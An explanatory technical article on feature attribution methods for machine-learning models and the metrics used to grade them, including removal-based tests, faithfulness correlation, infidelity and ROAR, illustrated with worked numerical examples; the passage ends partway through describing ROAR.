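# Metrics for comparing the quality of feature attribution explanations

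## Feature attributions and the properties they are graded on

A feature attribution assigns each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. People use attributions to find out why a model gave an answer and to catch models that rely on the wrong evidence. Many procedures compute attributions, and they often give different scores for the same output, so researchers have built metrics to grade the attributions.

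For example, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested an image classifier, a model that assigns a picture to a category. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the most probable category became "tennis ball". An attribution for "Pomeranian" based on these drops in probability gives the face high scores.

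For text, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a model to predict what kind of answer a question calls for. The model classed "how many townships have a population above 50" as a question about a number, and across such questions the attributions largely matched the rule a person would write, that "how many" signals a number. The attributions also revealed a flaw in the model, which counted the word "charles" in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley as evidence that the answer was yes or no.

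A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a score s = f(x). For a classifier, s is the score or probability of one class, usually the predicted one. An attribution method takes f and x and returns an attribution vector a = (a₁, …, a_d), where aᵢ is the score of feature i. A positive aᵢ usually means that feature i raised s, and a negative aᵢ usually means that it lowered s, though some methods return only magnitudes. For images, people usually display the vector as a heatmap, also known as a saliency map.

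### How the main methods assign scores

Several methods start from the gradient, the rate at which s changes with each xᵢ. Gradient saliency uses the size of that rate, aᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. The reasoning comes from linear models, where the weight on a pixel measures its importance. Close to any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient.

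Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value, aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂s/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is the feature's share of the total. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that, because of this multiplication, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball if black pixels have the value 0.

Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. Take a model with one feature whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature a score of zero, although it accounts for the whole output. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed, avoids this by starting from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x and adds up the gradients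 on the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the feature in the example now gets a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Two further methods alter the gradient to get cleaner heatmaps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes the backward pass that computes the gradient. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. At each ReLU, Guided Backpropagation discards the backward signal if either the signal or the unit's original input is negative. The result is no longer a true gradient, and it cannot show evidence against a class (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024,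 *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*).

*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse grids that each show where some visual pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and redistributes it backward layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. LRP is a set of constraints that more than one rule satisfies. One common rule gives the same scores as Input×Gradient up to a scaling factor,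 according to Wang and colleagues, so agreement between those two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

Other methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion, the grey-square procedure, covers part of the input and uses the drop in s as that part's score. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear one whose coefficients become the scores. SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features on one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only one has a certain set of desirable properties.

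Attention weights differ from other attributions because the model computes them as part of producing its output. In a language model, they set how strongly each position in the text draws on the others, and many people read them as importance scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object that when a network has other internal routes from input to output, attention shows only one of them.

### Why two methods disagree on one prediction

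Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues work out two attributions for this case. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from the baseline. Because x₁ is the smaller all the way along, it gets all the credit, and the attribution is (1, 0). The Shapley calculation switches the inputs on one at a time. The output rises only when the second is switched on, and each input is second in half of the orders, so the attribution is (½, ½). Occlusion gives (1, 1), since setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero.

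Although this model is fully known, there is no agreed answer about which vector is right. Sundararajan and his co-authors call a preference between the first two "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such conflicts to five choices that attribution methods make, often without stating them: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference to compare with, what path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to conserve when passing scores back through a network. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

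Raw scores from different methods are on different scales, which makes their disagreement harder to measure. LIME's scores, for instance, are coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP's add up to a probability. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022), 24 of the 25 data scientists interviewed said that such values are not directly comparable. The usual remedy is to compare rankings with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

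Take four features and two methods with these invented scores:

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

With n features and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences. Here D = 6 and n = 4, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The formula gives a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as a swap at the top, but the data scientists in the interviews typically looked only at the top five to ten features. Krishna and colleagues therefore also measured the share of top features that two methods have in common. In the table, the top two features are 1 and 2 for method A and 2 and 3 for method B, so the agreement is one half.

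They then compared six methods on the same predictions. For an image classifier with single pixels as features, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works by sampling, reached 0.90 on images, but they scored patches of neighbouring pixels, which is a much coarser task. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants described by only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. Among the gradient methods there, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad and Input×Gradient agreed with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between these two pairs was poor. This split matches a difference in the formulas, since only the second pair multiplies by the feature's value.

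Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had often encountered such disagreements in their own work. In a separate online study, in 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real network, so an explanation can't be checked against them. Wang and colleagues point out that there are d unknown scores and only one known output, so infinitely many score vectors add up correctly. Smilkov and colleagues relied on human judgment when they evaluated SmoothGrad in 2017, and said openly that they had no ground truth to measure against. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients. They also conceded that the speckle in a raw gradient map might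 be accurate, because the scattered pixels might really matter to the network. If so, smoothing makes the map nicer to look at but less accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Ribeiro et al. examined a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful heatmap for that model looks wrong because it highlights the snow, and a more plausible one that highlights the animal's face would be misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind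 in that situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Labels that people provide in advance are also unsuitable, because they record what the model ought to use, and an explanation should work even when the model is wrong. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the model's errors even though the highlights would not show what the model had used.

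Plausibility still matters, since an explanation that nobody can follow is of little use. But a reader cannot tell from a wrong-looking heatmap alone whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore always fail on some input. They recommend assessing how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and kinds of input.

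### The families of metric

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023), a software library for evaluating explanations, sorts the metrics into six families, described roughly below. Each family includes exceptions to the scoring direction given.

| Family | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with higher scores have more effect on the model's output | Higher |
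| Randomisation | Whether the attribution breaks down when the model's weights or training labels become random | Higher |
| Localisation | Whether the high scores fall inside a chosen region, such as a box around the object | Higher |
| Robustness | How much the attribution changes after a slight change to the input that leaves the output about the same | Lower |
| Complexity | How many features the attribution spreads its scores over | Lower |
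| Axiomatic | Whether the attribution has stated mathematical properties, such as completeness | Higher |

Some metrics outside the faithfulness family also provide evidence about faithfulness. Randomisation metrics, such as the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), do so because an attribution that stays the same when the weights are randomised cannot be describing what the network learned. Localisation metrics are more doubtful evidence. When a person draws the box that an attribution is scored against, a high score may show only that the attribution matches that person's idea of where the evidence lies. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the classifier.

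Axioms can rule out some attribution methods but seldom narrow the choice to one. In the example of the smaller of two inputs, completeness rules out occlusion because its scores add up to 2 when the output is 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, found 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one. These contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups, 25 of them usable for feature attributions. They sorted the groups by seven goals. The most common goal was faithfulness, which they call fidelity, with 18 groups aimed directly at it.

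Proposals cluster around a few ideas. Comparing explanations with known answers, on annotated or artificial data, is proposed in 119 references, and using the explanation to decide how to change the input is proposed in 75, while eight groups of metrics have only one reference each. These figures count original proposals, so they are weak evidence of how often people use a metric. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that few metrics have a threshold for a good score, so most results can only rank methods against each other. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

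## Removing features and measuring the change in output

Perturbation metrics test an attribution by removing the features it scores highly and measuring how the model's output changes. They need no human labels or correct attribution for comparison, because they test the attribution by rerunning the model on altered inputs.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing. An image classifier, for example, needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, such as black. Here x∖S denotes the input x with the features in a set S replaced, and x[S] denotes x with all features except those in S replaced. Most of the metrics use the drop in the model's output, f(x) − f(x∖S). They differ in which sets S they try and in whether they use only a list of the top features, the full ranking, or the attribution scores themselves.

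### Removing features in order of importance

The paper that introduced LRP contains an early version of the test, known as pixel flipping. Bach and colleagues used a network that recognised handwritten digits, with white pixels set to −1 and black pixels to 1, and flipped a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They flipped pixels in the order of their LRP scores and averaged the network's output for the correct digit over 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The output fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, but very slowly when they began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

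Some of the highest-scored pixels lay on the blank background. Flipping the highest-scored pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, because the gaps on the left distinguish the two digits. A metric that rewarded high scores only on the pen strokes would have counted this correct evidence as an error. But flipping a blank pixel adds ink, so the test inserts evidence for another digit as well as removing evidence for the right one. The test is also not as easy to apply to photographs. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road.

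Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. Their procedure, region perturbation, sorts the regions of an image by their scores into a sequence r₁, r₂, …, r_L and overwrites them one after another:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x,  x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k) for k = 1, …, L

Here g fills a square of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. Taking the regions from the highest score down is the "most relevant first" order, or MoRF. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop along the way:

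AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. A higher AOPC is better, since it means that the output fell early.

Suppose a model has four features and computes the score s = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so x₄ has no effect. Every feature equals 1, which gives a starting score of 7, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The attribution (4, 2, 1, 0) removes the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the score goes from 7 to 3, 1, 0 and 0. The drops from the starting score are 4, 6, 7 and 7, with a mean of 6. The attribution (2, 4, 1, 0) wrongly ranks feature 2 first, so the score goes from 7 to 5, 1, 0 and 0, and the mean drop is 5.5. AOPC also includes the zero drop at k = 0 and divides by five, which gives 4.8 and 4.4.

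These numbers mean little without a control. In this model, a random attribution has an expected mean drop of 4.375, because each removal takes away a quarter of the total on average. Most of the 5.5 would therefore occur even if the features were removed in random order. For this reason, Samek and colleagues plotted their results relative to a random order.

Removing features in the opposite order, "least relevant first" (LeRF), should keep the score high for as long as possible. In the example, the LeRF curve is 7, 7, 6, 4, 0 for the correct attribution and 7, 7, 6, 2, 0 for the other. The area between the LeRF and MoRF curves combines the two tests. Averaged over the four removals, the gap is 3.25 for the correct attribution and 2.25 for the other. Using the gap also helps avoid rewarding an attribution for the model's fragility. If a network's output collapses when any part of the image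 changes, every attribution gets a large MoRF drop, but the LeRF curve collapses too, so the gap stays small.

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, gradient saliency and deconvolution, an earlier method that also works backward through the network. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets and overwrote the first 100 regions, about 16% of each image. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. On one set of scene photographs, gradient saliency did worse than overwriting regions in random order, which they attributed to those images being unlike the classifier's training images. All five authors had also worked on the original LRP paper, but they argue that the test does not favour LRP because it does not depend on how a method computes its scores.

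Gradient saliency and removal tests can also rank features differently because they measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, from investments of x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, which is correct for someone deciding where to invest the next dollar. But a removal test would rank the first investment higher, because it contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second contributes $10,000.

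### Insertion and deletion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a pair of metrics for images. One of them, deletion, removes the highest-scored pixels first and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The MoRF test removes features in the same order but measures the area between the curve and the starting score. In the four-feature example, a mean drop of 6 from a starting score of 7 leaves a mean score of 1.

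Insertion begins with a degraded image and restores the highest-scored pixels first. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better. If the example starts from four zeros, the correct attribution gives outputs of 0, 4, 6, 7, 7 and the other gives 0, 2, 6, 7, 7. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as testing whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the prediction and insertion as testing whether they are sufficient.

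Restoring the top k features to an empty input gives the same input as removing all the others from the full one, so with the same replacement value, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve in reverse. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion metric removes the highest-ranked features first. In that order, the insertion and deletion areas carry the same information for an additive model like the one in the example, but can carry different information when features interact. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) derives a sum of 1 for the two areas whenever both use the same replacement, but its formula for deletion removes the highest-ranked features last.

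In practice, deletion and insertion usually use different replacements. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, since a classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. These altered images may be out of distribution, in which case the output can change for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

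"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares four methods on ImageNet photographs. RISE, the method it introduces, covers an image with thousands of random masks and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the class probability was high. On the ResNet50 network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 (lower is better) and an insertion score of 0.727 (higher is better). LIME had 0.122 and 0.694, Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677, and a sliding-window version of occlusion 0.142 and 0.662. The methods ranked in the same order on both metrics with a second network. RISE's lead is clear, but it makes its maps by masking pixels and recording the output, which is close to what the metrics do. The differences between LIME and Grad-CAM on deletion are too small to mean much without error bars, which the paper reports only for RISE.

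AOPC, insertion and deletion use only the ranking of the features, so making the top score a thousand times larger leaves the curves unchanged. It is therefore possible to search directly for the ranking with the best area under the curve. Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce attributions with a high insertion area, and it beat established methods on these metrics on average. Because the network was trained for this, its insertion score is weak independent evidence of quality, and its results on other kinds of metric, such as robustness, are more informative.

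A single ranking can be the best at every length only if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1. Interactions can break this condition. In the model s = 2x₁ + 3x₂x₃, with all features equal to 1, the best single feature to keep is x₁, but the best pair is x₂ and x₃. A ranking that starts with x₁ cannot have x₂ and x₃ as its first two features, so the ranking with the best area under the curve is a compromise between lengths.

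### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, evaluators often test a short list of words instead of a full ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, call such a list a rationale. Let R be the rationale and f the probability of the class the model originally predicted. The two metrics are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x[R])

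Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after deleting the rationale, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and lower is better, so a highly sufficient rationale confusingly has a sufficiency score near zero. The sufficiency score can be negative if the deleted words were evidence against the prediction.

To apply these metrics to an attribution, the evaluator takes its k highest-scored features as the rationale, so the order within the top k has no effect. In the four-feature example with k = 1, the correct attribution selects x₁ and has a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 3. The incorrect one selects x₂ and has a comprehensiveness of 2 and a sufficiency of 5. With k = 2, both select x₁ and x₂, so both have a comprehensiveness of 6 and a sufficiency of 1, even though the second attribution is wrong.

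The choice of k therefore affects the result, and DeYoung and colleagues set it separately for each data set. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that this makes scores from different data sets incomparable. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over several cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They call this average AOPC too, although it has only five points and applies to sufficiency as well as comprehensiveness. AOPC may therefore measure different things in text and image studies. Averaging over cut-offs also restores some of the ranking information, because a feature included at a smaller cut-off is counted more often.

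DeYoung and colleagues presented both metrics as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

### Comparing the scores with the size of the change

An attribution that gives one feature a score of 4 and another a score of 2 seems to say that the first matters twice as much. Testing this requires the sizes of the scores. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a metric now known as faithfulness correlation. It takes many random sets S of a fixed size, adds up the scores in each set, and correlates the sums with the drops:

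faithfulness correlation = corr_S ( Σᵢ∈S aᵢ , f(x) − f(x∖S) )

This is the Pearson correlation, and higher is better. Unlike in a MoRF curve, the removed sets do not depend on the attribution, so the evaluator can test every method on the same removals by reusing the sample. The number of possible sets is usually very large, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample of them may give an inaccurate estimate.

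Ancona and colleagues had earlier used this kind of correlation to study a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of exactly n features, the scores add up to the drop:

Σᵢ∈S aᵢ = f(x) − f(x∖S) for all S with |S| = n

The replacement value was 0. Sensitivity-n is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients when n equals the total number of features, and it is the definition of an occlusion score when n = 1.

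Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods give the same scores. This is because the attribution has only one score per feature, but those scores must account for the drop in output from removing any set of features. With four features, for example, four scores must account for 15 drops, one for each non-empty set.

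Since exact agreement isn't achievable, they measured the correlation for different set sizes n, using 100 random sets for each input. Occlusion did best for very small sets, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients better captured the joint effect of many features. On a simple network that judged film reviews and behaved almost linearly, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations. Faithfulness correlation measured at one fixed set size may favour a different method than it would at another size.

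Ranking metrics have the same weakness. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, starting with those each method ranked highest. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. Ancona and colleagues suggest that each blank pixel in the middle of the zero mattered little by itself but that several together mattered a good deal. The better-scoring method would therefore depend on whether the evaluator stopped after 10 pixels or 100.

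Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Their metric, infidelity, draws a random change I to the input and compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the one that occurs:

infidelity = E_I [ ( Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

E_I is the average over the random changes, and lower is better. A change can set features to a baseline, move them towards a noisy baseline, or blank out a random square of an image. The formula treats each score as the change in output per unit of change in the feature. Yeh and colleagues adjust the formula for methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores already include the feature's value, and advise against comparing the two kinds of attribution.

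The table shows how five attributions for the model s = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ score on four metrics. For the correlation and infidelity, the evaluator removes one feature at a time, each with equal probability.

| Attribution | Mean MoRF drop | Comprehensiveness, top 1 | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 4, 1, 0) | 5.5 | 2 | 0.54 | 2 |
| (5, 3, 2, 1) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
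| (40, 20, 10, 0) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 425.25 |
| (100, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 0.89 | 2,304 |

Mean drop and comprehensiveness give the last three attributions a perfect score because they rank the features correctly. Faithfulness correlation detects that the last one exaggerates the first feature, but it cannot detect a change of scale or a constant added to every score. For example, the attribution (5, 3, 2, 1) gives x₄ a nonzero score even though the model doesn't use it, and still has a correlation of 1. Infidelity detects all of these errors, but it also gives a worse score to a method that uses different units, even when the units make no difference to a reader who looks only at the top few features.

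The distribution of the perturbation I strongly affects infidelity and can determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues showed that several known methods minimise infidelity under some choice of distribution, up to multiplication by the feature's value. The gradient is optimal when one feature is changed by a tiny amount, occlusion when one feature is removed at a time, and the Shapley value when random sets of features are removed with certain weights. In their experiments with random squares on small colour photographs, an attribution computed to minimise infidelity scored 2.27, against 5.78 for SHAP and 16.03 for Integrated Gradients. When they switched to SHAP's own distribution, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

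They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained one model to tell birds from frogs using only the picture and another to do so using a caption printed beside it. Sixteen participants saw explanations and said which half of the image a model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity and between 47% and 53% of the time with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing. But the perturbation removed either the left or the right half of the image, and these were the two answers participants chose between. The result supports the metric in cases where the evaluator already knows which parts of the input to compare.

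DFKI, a German AI research centre, groups faithfulness correlation, sensitivity-n and infidelity together in its online catalogue of metrics because they differ mainly in how they change the input and how they measure the mismatch between the attributions and the change in output.

### When one feature can stand in for another

Let s = max(x₁, x₂), with both features equal to 1 and a replacement value of 0, so the output is 1. Suppose an explanation selects only x₁. Keeping only x₁ leaves the output at 1, so the sufficiency score is 0, which is perfect. Removing only x₁ also leaves the output at 1, because x₂ is still 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score for this model. The same may happen when a classifier processes a review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", since either word is enough for a positive classification.

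The two scores do not contradict each other. The feature x₁ is enough for the output but not needed for it. A model that returns the smaller of the two inputs has the opposite pattern:

| Model | Selected features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |

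Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get one overall score gives 0 for x₁ in both models, although x₁ is sufficient but unnecessary in the first and necessary but insufficient in the second. Reporting the two scores separately distinguishes these cases. But when the explanation selects both features, both scores are the same for the two models.

Ranking metrics cannot distinguish any attribution for the max model from a random one, because removing the features in either order gives the curve 1, 1, 0. Using the sizes of the scores doesn't solve the problem, because no pair of scores matches all three possible removals. Removing either feature alone causes no drop, so both scores would have to be 0, but removing both causes a drop of 1, so the scores would have to add up to 1. If the three removals are equally likely, the lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, for the attribution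 (⅓, ⅓), compared with 1/6 for the Shapley attribution (½, ½). Part of any infidelity score may therefore reflect interactions in the model that one score per feature cannot describe, and the metric does not separate this part from the method's errors.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on whether the explanation is meant to show that the prediction depends on the selected features or that those features are enough to support it. Their main case is the notice of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, partly so that applicants can improve their position. If either of two debts would be enough for a refusal, a notice that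 names only one of them passes the sufficiency test, but an applicant who pays off that debt will be refused again. Comprehensiveness would expose the omission, because removing the named debt alone does not change the lender's decision.

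## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

When an evaluator blanks out part of an image, the classifier's score may fall because the missing pixels carried information the model was using. It may also fall because the altered image is out of distribution, meaning it is so unlike the training images that the model no longer works properly on it. A removal metric counts the whole drop in the attribution's favour, whichever the cause.

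Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect of unfamiliar inputs can be. Their ResNet-50 network correctly classified 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on images altered in this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for classification, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

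Comparing each method with a random attribution only partly solves the problem, because random removal takes out pixels scattered across the image, while many attributions select compact regions, and the two patterns may disturb a network to different degrees. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) therefore adds a control that removes pixels at random from those the attribution selected.

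### Black, mean, blurred and inpainted pixels

Suppose an image is a row of three pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The dark pixel might be a dog's nose in pale fur. A model detects the nose by subtracting the middle pixel's brightness from the average of its neighbours, which gives a score of 0.8. The average brightness in the data set is 0.5. The table shows what happens when an evaluator removes the middle pixel in four different ways.

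| Replacement | New value | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Mean of the data set | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Blur (average of the three pixels) | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Inpainting from the two neighbours | 0.9 | 0 | 0.80 |

Suppose a model's only evidence in an image is a dark nose. Replacing the nose with black makes it look even darker and raises the model's score, while blurring it leaves a faint trace. Of these three methods, only inpainting removes the nose completely, because it fills the gap with content that fits the surroundings.

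In real photographs, black and mean-coloured patches also create hard edges, while blur preserves rough shapes and colours. *IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, describes drawing each new pixel from the range of brightness values in the image itself. This looks more realistic than black or blur but can still leave artefacts. Inpainting can add evidence that was not in the original image. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) removed 30% of the pixels from a small picture of a dog and filled the gaps with a generative network. The result looked more natural than the simpler replacements did, but the dog's coat changed colour and gained new patterns.

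Rong and colleagues also measured how the replacement affected accuracy. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a network with an accuracy of about 85%. Each time, they removed the same pixels, which were those scored highest by Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad.

| Replacement | Accuracy, top 10% removed | Accuracy, top 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 44.1% | 14.7% |
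| Weighted average of neighbours, plus noise | 67.7% | 45.6% |
| Generative network | 74.5% | 66.6% |

The attribution and the network are identical in all three rows, so scores obtained with different replacements can't be compared.

A more realistic replacement also changes what the drop means. If a region can be reconstructed from its surroundings, inpainting restores its information and the drop is small, even when the model relied on that region. The test then measures only the information the region added to its surroundings. Sarpong and Commey describe one such method, Prediction Difference Analysis, which averages the model's output over the likely values of the missing features, given the rest of the input. This avoids unrealistic inputs but requires a second model to estimate which values are likely.

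A replacement can favour attribution methods that make the same assumption about what "missing" means. In the three-pixel example, Integrated Gradients gives the nose a score of −0.1 from a black baseline and 0.4 from a mean baseline. Each score equals the drop for the same replacement in the table, so an evaluator who uses the mean will find the second attribution perfect and the first one wrong. Occlusion has the same advantage when it and the test fill gaps the same way. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compares heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated images. It acknowledges this weakness in its main test, because both the test and the occlusion method it evaluates blur the removed pixels, and therefore includes a control run with mean replacement.

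*MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for one family of image networks, chooses mean colour in advance as its main replacement, then repeats the test with blur on the same attributions. A ranking of methods that stays the same when the replacement changes is more credible, though all the replacements may share a bias.

### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed, deals with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. It works as follows:

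1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further versions of the data set with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each version, train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

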